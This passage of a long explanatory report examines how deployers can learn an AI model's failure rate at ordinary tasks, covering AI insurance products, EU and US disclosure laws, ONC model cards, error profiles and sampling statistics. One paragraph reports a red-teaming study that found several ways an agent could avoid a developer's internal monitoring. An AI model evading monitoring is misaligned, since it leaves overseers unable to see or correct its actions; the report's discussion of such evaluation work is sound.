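The 80% is a share of requests, not of policies. AIG obtained the right to use an exclusion but said it had no plans to use it. As of March 2026, according to Trout and colleagues, more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents still came from "silent" cover, meaning older policies that neither mention nor exclude AI. A customer with such a policy may not learn whether it is covered until it makes a claim.

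Jia and colleagues reproduce a table, adapted from the broker Aon, that compares 14 kinds of AI loss with eight types of policy. Of the 112 combinations, 83 are excluded, 19 have limited cover and 10 have cover available. CSIS incorrectly counts 90 exclusions. According to the table, customers may be able to add custom cover where there is an exclusion.

CSIS warns that many businesses rule out activities they can't insure. That may be true of a hospital or a company whose clients demand proof of insurance. It is less true of the contracts firm, whose liability policy would never have covered its own late fees and missed discounts. The exclusions would matter to the firm if a supplier sued it, or if it began extracting payment terms for other companies.

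### What insurers do sell

A smaller group of insurers has gone the other way and offers explicit cover for AI. The main products that CSIS and Jia and colleagues describe differ in what has to happen before they pay:

| Insurer | What leads to payment | Conditions and limits |
|---|---|---|
| Munich Re, since 2018 | Performance falls below an agreed accuracy or error rate | Its experts examine the model, and the error rate feeds into the price |
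| AXA XL, since October 2024 | Poisoned training data, infringement of usage rights, or breaches of the EU's AI Act | Covers a company's own generative AI models, not its use of services such as ChatGPT |
| Armilla, since April 2025 | Legal costs and damages from errors, hallucinations, underperformance or breaches of regulation | Up to $25 million; two Lloyd's syndicates back the policies |
| AIUC, since July 2025 | Losses caused by AI agents | The customer's agent must pass AIUC's own standard, with outside tests every quarter; up to $50 million |
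| Testudo, since January 2026 | A lawsuit over the customer's use of generative AI | For medium and large companies |

Fortune (2025) described AIUC's plan at its launch as a combination of insurance, audits and certification. Others have followed with simpler products. Corgi launched AI cover in May 2026, according to Insurance Journal's *Tech Update* (2026), and CFC added explicit AI cover to seven types of policy in June. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* lists 14 such products and additions to existing policies. It treats its count of covered risks as an upper bound because it relies on insurers' public descriptions, including marketing, and a policy's actual wording may be narrower.

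Munich Re's approach comes closest to what the contracts firm needs, because nobody has to sue. Suppose such a policy sets the agreed failure rate at 2% and pays $50 for every error above it. If the model fails 5% of the time, the firm has 600 errors above the threshold and receives $30,000 for the month. At 1.5% it receives nothing. The firm still bears the loss from the errors it expected, so the policy covers only the risk that the estimate was too low.

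Such a contract has to specify the conditions that any failure rate depends on, above all the task distribution. Otherwise the firm could trigger a payment by giving clerks the easy contracts and the model only the amended scans. This would raise the measured failure rate at the first invented firm from 2.1% to 20%, even though the model had not got worse.

A lawsuit is a much less useful trigger for this firm, because few suppliers would sue over a late payment and none would sue over a missed discount.

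### How far testing replaces disclosure

A Gallagher Re executive quoted by The Royal Gazette asked whether to "look at the lawsuits" or "plug into people's AI systems and stress-test them". Trout and colleagues recommend testing, using results on realistic tasks in place of the claims records that insurers normally rely on. A test applies to the customer's current system, whereas claims records average over many systems and quickly go out of date. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) proposes measuring risk in even more detail, from the recorded steps of an agent on a particular task for a particular customer.

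Trout and colleagues also want insurers to ask for pre-launch test results, records of later incidents, evidence that the customer can undo a bad update, and plans for responding to failures. Ideally, the customer would report how often its staff override the system. Insurers would also ask who manages AI risk, what powers those people have, and whether they can explain the main safeguards.

The contracts firm could supply almost all of this without the developer's help. One exception is evidence about the model's training data. An insurer therefore has little need of a system card to price the risk of ordinary errors. The 200-contract trial described earlier costs $400 and usually distinguishes a 1% failure rate from a 5% one, which is enough to charge the two kinds of firm different prices. A firm with a low rate also has good reason to volunteer its results.

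Nuclear power offers some evidence that inspection can make up for missing claims data. By the 1970s, insurers had estimated that a serious incident would occur about once in 400 years of a reactor's operation, while a government report estimated once in 20,000 years. Trout and colleagues report that a later study found the insurers' estimate was of the right order of magnitude, which they credit partly to the insurers' engineers and site inspections.

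But testing is a poor way to price rare, expensive errors, because a short trial can easily miss them. If the firm sends $50,000 to the wrong account twice a month, even a test of 3,000 contracts has a 74% chance of finding no such error. After a test that found none, the error rate could still be as high as about one in 1,000, which would mean $1 million a month in wrong payments. The insurer will therefore probably cap each payment or add a large loading to the premium, even if the true rate is zero.

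Developers could help insurers because some see millions of conversations, and they know when they change a model or its filters. AIUC requires new tests every quarter, but a model can change between tests, as the hourly checks described earlier showed. If developers told insurers about a change on the day it happened, insurers could test again immediately.

Trout and colleagues also recommend that insurers, for now, exclude losses from failures of the underlying model, such as hallucinations and outages. This exclusion could remove most of the contracts firm's cover. If the model invents a due date, the insurer could blame the model and refuse to pay, while the firm could blame its own instructions or a bad scan. Trout and colleagues acknowledge that such disputes are often impossible to settle without proper logs. Customers should therefore check whether a policy that advertises cover for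 AI errors excludes those caused by the underlying model.

### One flaw, thousands of claims

Insurers want that exclusion because pooling works only when most customers' losses are unrelated. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 firms, each with a 1% chance of losing $1 million in any given year. The insurer expects ten losses a year. If the losses are independent, there will be more than 20 only about once every 600 years, so $20 million is nearly always enough to cover a year's losses.

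If instead all the firms depend on one model, and every loss comes from the same flaw, the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $1 billion in the other. Expected claims are still $10 million a year, but premiums at that price would take a century to cover the bad year. More customers make the bad year worse, because 2,000 firms would claim $2 billion.

The insurer could spread its customers across three developers. If their models fail independently, the largest single event falls to about $333 million, though such events happen three times as often. The insurer can't spread them much further while three developers supply most deployments. A single court ruling on who is liable for AI errors could also affect customers of all three.

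Trout and colleagues point out that most companies that build AI applications have a backup model from another developer. Software can detect an outage and switch to the backup, but if the model keeps running and starts to misread due dates, nothing triggers the switch.

Shared technology has already caused large losses. Insurance Business' *Insurers cannot price what they cannot evaluate, Gallagher Re warns* cites loss estimates of $5 billion to $15 billion for an outage at a major technology provider in November 2025. CSIS argues that cyber losses are easier to pool than AI losses because a breach at one company doesn't automatically spread to others with the same software. But it also cites the 2024 outage at the security company CrowdStrike, which did spread through shared software, so the difference between cyber and AI insurance is probably one of degree.

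Insurers can't rely on the developers to pay either. OpenAI was reportedly insured for up to $300 million against emerging AI risks in 2025. CSIS recommends an arrangement like American nuclear insurance, in which the US government would prepare to cover the largest losses after developers and insurers have paid a substantial share. That would make the worst case easier to insure, but it wouldn't help anyone estimate how often models fail.

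### Shared incidents and outside checks

CSIS and Trout and colleagues both want a shared database of AI incidents. They propose that less serious cases be reported voluntarily and anonymously to NIST, the US standards agency, through a system modelled on the one pilots use to report near misses. Companies would have to report severe cases. Most of these reports would be safer to share than reports of security flaws, because an attacker learns little from knowing that a model misread a date.

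A similar scheme seems to have worked for anaesthetists. In the 1980s, their American professional society began working with insurers to study past malpractice claims and develop safer procedures. Insurers cut premiums by 15% to 25% for anaesthetists who adopted these procedures. Deaths fell from one in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to one in 100,000 in the 1990s, though other medical advances probably contributed.

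The main weakness of such a database for pricing is that it counts failures but not successes. Reports of 200 wrong due dates could mean a failure rate of 1% or 0.01%, depending on whether the systems had read 20,000 contracts or 2 million. The fields that Trout and colleagues suggest for each incident include the model, the harm and the estimated loss, but not the amount of use. They want insurers to track use separately, ideally with data from developers. The database would also miss many errors because nobody would notice them. It would therefore be more useful for estimating the cost of failures than their frequency.

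CSIS's other main proposal is for governments to license independent organisations that check AI systems against a set standard. Connecticut plans to license up to five in a pilot from July 2027. (Fathom, the non-profit that developed the licensing idea, sponsored the CSIS paper. *Underwriting the Agent Economy*'s lead author works for AIUC, which sells its own standard.) The law professor Gabriel Weil objects that developers who choose and pay their checkers will shop for lenient ones, as banks did with credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. CSIS replies that licensing and conflict-of-interest rules would make such shopping harder. An insurer that relied on a lenient check would also lose its own money.

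Such checks would help an insurer most if they included tests on work like the customer's. A certificate that the contracts firm keeps logs and controls access to its system would not help the insurer tell a 1% failure rate from a 5% one, because the firm could do both of those things at either rate.

Some experts doubt that insurers need any of this. The insurance scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey argued in May 2026 that fears about AI's insurability will prove "either exaggerated or unwarranted". Existing policies already pay some AI claims, and Abraham and Sharkey expect a specialist market to develop as it did for cyberattacks. Cyber insurance began in the late 1990s with little data and now brings in about $16 billion a year in premiums. Large insurers formed a company to pool their data only in 2021.

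That history shows that insurers can sell cover before they have good data. However, Trout and colleagues report that premiums have swung sharply and that, among businesses with cyber insurance, policies cover only 28% of the losses from an average breach. Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who studied the market for lessons about AI, found that insurers competed on price and breadth of cover while their security requirements stayed superficial. If AI insurance develops the same way, the contracts firm may soon find it easy to buy a policy, but it will learn little from the price about how often its own system fails.

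## What must developers tell deployers and regulators by law?

So far, the main AI laws in the European Union and the United States don't require developers to tell deployers how often a general-purpose model fails at ordinary tasks. A few rules require accuracy figures, but only for finished systems in sensitive fields such as lending and medicine.

| Law | Who must tell whom | Is an error rate required? | On which cases? | Can the recipient check it? |
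|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Developer tells firms that build on the model | No | None | There is no figure to check |
| The same | Developer gives authorities its test results on request | Only if the developer has one | The developer's choice | Yes, because the EU's AI Office can test the model |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems, from December 2027 | Seller of the system tells deployers | Yes, as "accuracy" | Data suited to the intended purpose | Only by testing the system itself |
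| California's SB 53 | Developer tells the public and the state | No | None | There is no figure to check |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | The same | No | None | There is no figure to check |
| Colorado's SB 26-189, from January 2027 | Seller of the system tells deployers | No | None | There is no figure to check |
| US health software rule, until 28 December 2026 | Software vendor tells hospitals | Yes, as "validity" | Data from the same source as the training data, and other data if available | Only by testing the tool itself |

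### What EU law requires of model developers

The AI Act uses "provider" for both a company that trains a general-purpose model and one that builds a finished system on it. The contracts firm wrote its own software around a model, so it probably counts as a provider of an AI system, which entitles it to documentation from the model's developer. A firm that only pasted its contracts into ChatGPT would not be entitled to that documentation.

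Under the amended text on the European Commission's *Article 53* page, developers must keep technical documentation, including the results of their evaluations, and give it to the EU's AI Office and national authorities on request. Their duty to firms that build on the model is instead to provide enough information for "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model, and for those firms to comply with the AI Act themselves.

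The European Commission's *Annex XII* page lists the minimum that the documentation for those firms must contain. The eight general items include the model's intended tasks, release date, size and licence. The three technical items cover what a firm needs to connect the model to its software, the format and maximum size of inputs and outputs (such as the longest contract the model can take in), and the data used to develop the model. A developer could complete the list without giving any test results, such as how often the model gets a contract's late fee wrong.

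Because the list is only a minimum, the firm could argue that nobody can understand a model's limitations without some failure rates. The developer could reply that a sentence about hallucinations already describes a limitation, and that Article 53 protects trade secrets and confidential business information.

The contracts firm has a better chance of getting information under the EU's voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed. In the text reproduced in AGORA's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter*, signatories commit to keep their documentation up to date and to give downstream firms the relevant parts. Downstream firms can also request further information they need to understand the model's capabilities and limitations, and signatories should normally answer within 14 days. The contracts firm could ask for results on amended scans,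 but a developer that has never tested any could only reply that it has no results.

Signing the code doesn't seem to have changed much at first. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) found that signatories scored slightly higher than other companies, mostly because they disclosed more about matters such as usage policies. The duties were only a few months old then. The index also found that companies often gave too little detail for outsiders to reproduce their evaluations, and that no company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its tests. Even if the law made developers publish a failure rate, a deployer would need both kinds of information to check it.

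The European Commission could add failure rates to the list without a new law, because Article 53 lets it amend the annexes as technology develops. It can also set standard methods of measurement to make documentation comparable and verifiable, but this power is aimed mainly at the computing power and energy used in training, so a standard for measuring errors may come later.

Free, open models are exempt from both documentation duties unless they pose "systemic risk". Developers of models that do pose such risk, generally the most capable ones, must also test for and reduce large-scale dangers and report serious incidents. Although these extra duties matter a great deal for dangers such as weapons and cyberattacks, they have hardly any bearing on a model's errors about payment terms.

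### Accuracy figures for high-risk systems

The Act requires more for high-risk systems, which include software for screening loan and job applicants. The European Commission's *Article 13* page says that instructions for use must state a system's level of accuracy and the metrics used to measure it. A longer excerpt from the law firm Mishcon de Reya refers to the accuracy "against which the high-risk AI system has been tested and validated". The clause also covers the accuracy that users can expect and any known circumstances that might change it. Where appropriate, the seller must also report performance for particular groups of people.

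This is close to a failure rate for a stated task. The duty falls on the company that sells the finished system, which may have built it on a model from OpenAI or Google. That seems sensible, because the seller knows what the system is for and can collect suitable test cases, while the model's developer may not know that anyone is using it to screen loans.

The Act requires test data that represent the people and places the system is meant for, but a particular lender's applicants may differ from them. If the seller tested mostly salaried applicants and the lender serves self-employed builders, the lender has the same problem as a firm with unusual contracts. The lender also has no right to the seller's test data, so it can check the figure only by running its own cases through the system.

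Accuracy can also be a poor measure of failure. If 3% of borrowers default, a system that approves everyone is 97% accurate but identifies none of the defaulters. Recital 74, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, urges sellers to avoid misleading statements about performance, but the Act lets them choose the metric.

None of these duties apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but amendments known as the Digital Omnibus came into force on 27 July and delayed them, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. They now start on 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as credit and hiring, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* by AKOS, the Slovenian regulator. For AI in products that already need safety approval, they start on 2 August 2028. A lender that buys a system this winter will get an accuracy figure only if the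 seller volunteers it or the contract requires it. The duties won't help the contracts firm even in 2028, because extracting payment terms is not a high-risk use.

### American state laws

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of the most powerful models. For each new model, they must publish its release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions on use. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk. All developers covered by the law must report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days.

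The law defines catastrophic risk so narrowly that it would exclude ordinary errors, however many there were. Suppose a faulty update spoils every extraction for a month at 1,000 firms like the invented one. At $60 an error, the firms lose $1.2 billion, more than the law's threshold of $1 billion in damage. But the damage must also come from help with a weapon of mass destruction, from a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or from a model that escapes control. Misread due dates fit none of these categories, so the developer would not have to report them.

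New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, closely follows California's law. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and creates an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee developers. Like California's law, it doesn't require them to disclose ordinary error rates. There is a good case for regulating catastrophes first, because a customer can test a model on its own contracts and stop paying for it, but a cyberattack can harm people who were never customers.

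Colorado has focused on AI used in decisions about people. Its 2024 law would have made developers of high-risk systems tell deployers how they had evaluated performance. The state postponed that law and in May 2026 replaced it with a narrower one, SB 26-189, which is due to apply from 1 January 2027. The new law covers automated systems that influence decisions on matters such as jobs, loans and housing. Developers must tell deployers the system's intended uses, kinds of training data and known limitations, and explain how to use it properly, but they don't have to state an error rate.

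Developers that publish a failure rate can face legal action if they can't support it. In 2024, the Texas attorney general settled a case against Pieces Technologies, which sold hospitals an AI system that summarised patients' records. Pieces had advertised fewer than one severe hallucination per 100,000 summaries, and the attorney general alleged that its figures were probably inaccurate. Pieces denied wrongdoing but agreed to define any such metric in its marketing and explain the calculation. To support a rate that low with 95% confidence, a company would have to check about 300,000 summaries and find no severe hallucinations.

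The Federal Trade Commission brought a similar case in 2025 against Workado, which had advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate. The agency alleged that the detector's model worked well only on academic writing, and cited a test on general text in which the model was right 53% of the time. Such cases discourage companies from publishing false figures, but a company can also avoid the risk by publishing no figures.

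### A rule that required validation results

Since January 2025, American hospitals have had information closer to what a deployer needs. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) certifies medical records software. To be certified, vendors have had to give users 31 facts about any predictive tool their software includes, such as a sepsis alert. The list in ONC's guide, *Decision support interventions* (2024), includes who paid for the tool, which patients it is for, its known risks and how often the vendor updates it.

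The list also asks for results on three kinds of data:

| Data | May the vendor mark the result "not available"? |
|---|---|
| Test data from the same source as the training data | No |
| Data from a different source | Yes |
| Local data | Yes |

Vendors may mark 11 of the 31 facts as unavailable, including everything on outside validation and on whether the tool has reduced deaths or hospital stays. The only result they must report is their own, which is the most likely to make the tool look good. Epic's sepsis program, for example, did much worse in Michigan than Epic had reported. A vendor could comply by publishing its own figure and leaving the space for outside results empty. The term "validity" also doesn't specify a measure, so a hospital might get an AUROC and still not know how many patients with sepsis the program would miss.

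Still, a labeled field is informative even when it's empty. A hospital that sees "not available" next to external data knows that it may be the first to test the tool on different patients. Annex XII has no such fields, so a firm that reads a complete set of EU documentation can't tell whether the developer has no results or has chosen not to share them.

ONC is now withdrawing these requirements. It had proposed to remove 34 of the 60 criteria in its certification programme and to "fully remove" the AI model cards (ONC's proposal page, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*). The final rule removes only 14 criteria and revises seven (Vaidya 2026, *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*), but it still removes the model cards. It also removes vendors' duty to manage the risks of their predictive tools (Pennic 2026, *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to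 Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*). GAO's report to Congress on the rule, *Department of Health and Human Services*, gives the date as 28 December 2026.

According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), a commentary on medical AI, ONC's reasons for removing the cards were that clinicians rarely opened them during care, that compliance discouraged investment, and that other federal rules cover the safety of algorithms. A large majority of public comments opposed the removal, and some pointed out that the cards' main readers were hospitals' purchasing and safety teams. The commenters have the better argument. Although a doctor on a night shift has little use for a validation table, it helps a committee choose between two sepsis alerts, even if the committee may need to read it only once.

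ONC also expects lower barriers to bring more competition and give hospitals more choice. That could well happen, but more choice helps less if buyers can't tell the products apart, the problem Akerlof described. Large hospital groups can write the 31 facts into their contracts, as Nonalgorithmic recommends, but a small rural hospital may have to take the vendor's standard terms.

### What regulators and outside assessors can see

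A government can learn much more than a label contains by recording what happens after the software produces its answer. In six states, Medicare, the American public health insurance program for older people, is piloting the use of AI to help decide whether to approve certain treatments. Nonalgorithmic describes records that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, obtained through a lawsuit. They show that the AI approved 62% of requests in Texas, while 84% were approved after human clinical review.

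Staff therefore approved 58% of the requests that the AI had not approved (22 of every 38). That is an error rate if the AI was meant to identify requests that deserved refusal, but if it was meant to pass anything doubtful to a person, it may have worked as intended. The records also show that the government sent compliance demands to four of its six vendors in the first three months. It didn't tell the public, so other buyers of the same software could not have taken the problems behind those demands into account.

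Outside evaluators get their deepest access to general-purpose models at the developers. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that six staff members of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, would have access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) describes agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each with an agreed scope. The four organizations publish independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

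This kind of access reveals things that customers could not learn from a model's answers. METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026) reported several ways an agent could avoid OpenAI's monitoring. It also found that, when the tests began, OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, in which models learn from rewards. But these assessors mostly study whether models might deceive people, evade control or cause serious harm. They could check a failure rate for payment terms only if somebody made that part of their work.

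Much would then depend on what developers were allowed to redact. A deployer could still estimate a failure rate if the developer withheld the name of a confidential test set, but not if it reported "12 failures" and withheld the number of runs. SB 53 sets a useful precedent by requiring developers who redact their published documents to describe what kind of information they removed and why, and to keep the full version for five years.

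Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, under a voluntary accord with the White House. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the companies will be choosing auditors before the standards are settled. An audit of internal controls can establish whether a company runs the tests it says it runs, but it doesn't by itself produce an error rate for any customer.

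Congress has three major proposals for regulating frontier models, but none has become law. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, compared them in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could evaluate frontier models and block dangerous ones. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model's release, while Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, still a draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. The contracts firm is a customer rather than a third party, so this liability would probably not cover its late fees. All three proposals are mainly about dangerous models.

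### What a mandatory error profile could contain

Cofone and Strandburg offer a legal model that starts from ordinary errors. Their term "error profile" means the distribution of a system's error rates across groups of people. Cofone and Strandburg would have disclosure proceed in stages:

1. The organisation that makes the decisions discloses its error rates and how they differ between groups.
2. If errors fall much more heavily on one group, or mostly in one direction, such as wrongful refusals, the law presumes that it must disclose more.
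3. The organisation can rebut the presumption by justifying the pattern. Otherwise, it discloses further details, such as the characteristics of its training data, to the public or to a narrower audience.

They designed this for decisions about people, such as loans and jobs. But a regulator could require a similar profile for kinds of document. Here is what a developer might publish about extracting payment terms, with invented figures that match the failure rates in the first section's example:

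| Kind of contract | Cases tested | Cases with an error | Failure rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard form | 2,000 | 10 | 0.5% | 0.3% to 0.9% |
| Individually negotiated text | 1,000 | 30 | 3% | 2.1% to 4.3% |
| Scanned original with later amendments | 500 | 100 | 20% | 17% to 24% |
| **All cases** | **3,500** | **140** | **4%** | **3.4% to 4.7%** |

Given only the overall failure rate of 4%, both invented firms would check every contract, because 4% is above the break-even rate of 3.3%. With the full table, each firm can weight the rows by its own share of each kind. The first firm's estimate is then 2.1%, with an interval of about 1.7% to 2.5%, so it can stop checking every contract. The second firm's estimate is 5.4%, with an interval of about 4.6% to 6.2%, so it should keep checking them all. With the three extra rows, the first firm saves $14,800 a month, because it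 avoids $40,000 in checks and takes on $25,200 in losses from errors.

This works only if the model fails on each kind of contract about as often at the firms as in the test, so the profile would also have to describe the test method. That description would have to include the model version, instructions and reasoning effort, how the developer chose the cases, and how often the grader was wrong.

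The last element would be a forecast of the model's failure rates in real use, which the developer would make before release. Some months after release, it would publish the rates it had found. OpenAI has already done this for some failures by replaying conversations. A regulator should hold a dated copy of each forecast in case the developer later revises it. But it shouldn't fine developers whose failure rates exceed their forecasts, because they would respond by forecasting much higher rates than they expected.

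For payment terms, the developer would need deployers' help with the second half of the forecast, because it rarely learns which dates were wrong. One possible mechanism is in the health software rule, which requires certified software to let clinicians record feedback on alerts based on published medical evidence, and to let the hospital export that feedback along with the action taken. The rule didn't extend this requirement to predictive tools, where it would arguably have been more useful. A similar feature in contract software could send the developer a count of corrected fields without sending the contracts.

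### Objections to mandatory profiles

One objection is that people will use the figures to game the system. Cofone and Strandburg are mainly concerned with people who learn how a system works and use that to get a loan or job they shouldn't have. Overall error rates are of little use to such people, though very detailed ones might help. For example, a supplier who knew that the model often missed discounts on amended scans could put its discounts in an amendment and collect the full price. The supplier would first have to know which model the firm used, so the risk seems small for payment terms. The risk is much larger for security, because attackers could use a list of the attacks that work best. Those figures should go only to regulators and vetted customers.

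Developers can game a profile more easily than suppliers can. They could train on the test cases, or merge amended scans into a large category called "other documents". To address this, a rule could have an outside assessor hold the test cases and replace them regularly, and have the regulator define the categories. It would be harder to stop developers from improving their models only on the tasks with published figures, but that is less of a problem if many deployers need those tasks.

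Cost was one of ONC's reasons for dropping the model cards. The department that oversees ONC estimates that the new rule will save $1.55 billion, which Pennic reports is equivalent to $108.1 million a year indefinitely. The cards account for only part of these savings, because the estimate covers all the rule's changes. The full amount is about $18,000 a year for each of the roughly 6,000 American hospitals, and a hospital could easily spend more than that to validate one predictive tool itself.

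The contracts example supports the same conclusion. At $2 a case, a clerk could check the developer's 3,500 extractions for $7,000. If 1,000 firms each ran the 200-contract trial instead, they would spend a total of $400,000. Many firms would still want a small trial of their own, and good reference answers cost more than a single clerk's check, but the developer's test would have to cost more than 50 times as much before the separate trials were cheaper. For a small developer with ten customers, the separate trials would cost less, at $4,000, which is a good reason to exempt such companies.

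Trade secrecy is a weak objection to publishing the error table, since any customer could produce a similar one by running its own contracts through the model. The objection is stronger for results from production traffic, which could reveal who a developer's customers are and what they do. Cofone and Strandburg propose varying the disclosure by audience. An assessor could see the traffic and confirm the failure rate, while the public would see only the rate.

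The remaining obstacle is that no developer could publish a profile for every use, but a regulator wouldn't need to require that. Anthropic already sorts its traffic into tasks for its Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude, so a developer can find out which uses are most common. A rule could require profiles for perhaps 50 of these, with priority for tasks where customers are slow to notice errors. Extracting data from business documents would probably be one of them.

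For everything else, the EU's approach to high-risk systems is more practical, because it puts the duty on the company that sells a system for a particular use. A company that sells contract software to thousands of firms can reasonably be expected to know how often the software gets a due date wrong. The invented firm built its own system instead of buying one, so a law of this kind would leave it to work out its own failure rate.

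## How can a deployer measure the failure rate itself?

The contracts firm can measure its failure rate to within about one percentage point for roughly $1,500, without any help from the developer. It needs 753 of its own contracts and a clerk to grade the results:

1. Define failure. The firm might count a contract as a failure if any of the four fields is wrong, and record blanks separately. Two clerks should then grade the same 50 outputs. If they often disagree, the definition is too vague. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* recommends test cases on which two experts would independently reach the same verdict.
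2. Draw a random sample of real cases. A computer should pick them from all the contracts of the past few months. The latest 753 might come mostly from one office, and contracts that caused complaints would give far too high a rate.
3. Fix the configuration. The firm should write down the model version, instructions, reasoning effort, and what happens when a filter blocks a request. If staff tuned the instructions on certain contracts, those contracts should not be in the sample.
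4. Run each contract once, through the same software as in daily use, and keep the outputs.
5. Grade the outputs. The clerk should read the terms in the signed contract before looking at the model's answer, because it is easy to agree with a plausible date.
6. Calculate the failure rate and its interval.
7. Repeat the test when the model, the instructions or the work changes.

The firm also has to decide how far back the sample should go. A long period covers seasonal changes, but work from a short, recent period is more like next month's. Williams and colleagues chose a long period for their forecasts of ChatGPT's behaviour, but their later analysis suggested that the most recent conversations might have worked better.

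### How many contracts to grade

For an expected failure rate p and a margin of error d at 95% confidence, the number of cases needed is about

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d²

If the expected failure rate (p) is 2% and the margin of error (d) is one percentage point, the required sample size (n) is 753 contracts. The total number of contracts hardly matters, so a firm with 2 million a month would need about the same sample as one with 20,000.

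Suppose the clerk finds 15 errors in the 753 contracts. The formula gives a range of 1% to 3%. The Wilson interval, which is more accurate for low rates, gives 1.2% to 3.3%, and the top of that range is just below the rate at which checking every contract pays for itself. Halving the margin of error would take four times as many contracts, or 3,012, and cost about $6,000. That might be worthwhile for a firm so close to the break-even rate, but a firm that found 60 errors in 753 contracts would already know that it should check everything.

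The firm should choose the sample size in advance. If it looks at the results every 50 contracts and stops as soon as they seem good, it may stop on a lucky run. Even at a true failure rate of 5%, the first 50 contracts will contain at most one error 28% of the time.

The formula doesn't work if the clerk finds no errors, because it then gives a margin of zero. Instead, the firm can work out how high the true failure rate, p, could be before a clean result became implausible. The chance of no failures in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. This is called the rule of three. If the clerk finds no failures in 3,000 contracts, the upper limit is about 0.1%, or 20 wrong records a month. With only 200 contracts, the limit is 1.5%.

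The rule assumes that the grader catches every failure. If the grader catches only 90% of failures, finding none in 3,000 contracts supports a limit of about 0.11% rather than 0.1%. If it catches only half, the limit doubles to about 0.2%.

### Sampling by kind of contract

A random sample of 750 contracts would contain only about 37 amended scans at the firm where they make up 5% of the work, although these scans cause almost half of its errors. The firm can choose how many of each kind to grade instead, a method called stratified sampling:

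| Kind of contract | Share of the work | Random sample | Sample planned for precision | Equal numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard form | 70% | 525 | 330 | 250 |
| Individually negotiated text | 25% | 188 | 286 | 250 |
| Scanned original with later amendments | 5% | 37 | 134 | 250 |
| **Margin of error for the overall rate** | | **±1.0 point** | **±0.8 points** | **±0.85 points** |

The planned sample gives the most precise overall rate, but to design it the firm has to guess how often the model fails on each kind of contract. Sampling equal numbers of each kind is almost as precise and doesn't require guessing. It also gives a much better estimate for the amended scans alone, which helps if the firm is considering sending all of those to a clerk.

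The firm must still choose contracts at random within each kind, and it has to weight the results by each kind's share of the work. In the planned sample, the clerk would find about 37 errors in 750 contracts, an unweighted failure rate of about 5%, while the weighted rate is 2.1%.

### Letting a model do the grading

A clerk would charge $40,000 to grade a whole month's contracts. Software can do it for much less, but it makes mistakes. An ordinary program can check that a due date is a real date, or compare it with a known answer, though it may reject "thirty days" because the answer key says "30". A language model can handle such variations, but its grades may change between runs, and Anthropic advises calibrating them against human grades.

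Suppose a model grades all 20,000 contracts and flags 4% of them as wrong. The firm knows from earlier tests that this grader catches 90% of failures and passes 98% of correct outputs, so it raises a false alarm on the other 2%. If f is the share flagged, c the share of failures caught and a the share of correct outputs wrongly flagged, then

f = c × p + a × (1 − p)

and therefore

p = (f − a) / (c − a) = (4% − 2%) / (90% − 2%) = 2.3%

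Of the 800 contracts flagged, about 409 are wrong and 391 are correct, and the grader missed another 45 failures. Correcting the failure rate from 4% to 2.3% changes the firm's decision. At 4% it would check every contract, but at 2.3% checking them all would cost nearly $13,000 a month more than the errors do.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends this correction, which dates from a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen. In simulations with a grader that caught 70% of wrong answers and passed 90% of correct ones, 95% confidence intervals based on the uncorrected score almost never contained the true accuracy. The corrected intervals contained it about 95% of the time.

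The correction is only as good as the estimates of the grader's mistakes. When failures are uncommon, false alarms matter much more than misses:

| Grader's true performance | Corrected failure rate when it flags 4% |
|---|---|
| Catches 90%, 2% false alarms | 2.3% |
| Catches 80%, 2% false alarms | 2.6% |
| Catches 90%, 1% false alarms | 3.4% |
| Catches 90%, 3% false alarms | 1.1% |

A one-point change in the false-alarm rate can move the result across the break-even rate. The firm should therefore spend most of its clerk's time on correct outputs. It should test this grader on about 11 correct outputs for each wrong one, according to Lee and colleagues' formula.

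The correction needs many outputs that people have graded. If the 90% and 98% came from 50 wrong outputs and 200 correct ones, the interval for the failure rate runs from zero to about 4.2%. With 2,000 correct outputs instead of 200, it runs from 1.5% to 3.1%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) also warns that corrected estimates can become unstable when people have graded only a few cases. The estimate can even be negative. If the grader had flagged 1.5% of the contracts, the formula would give −0.6%, probably because the false-alarm rate is lower than the 2% the firm estimated.

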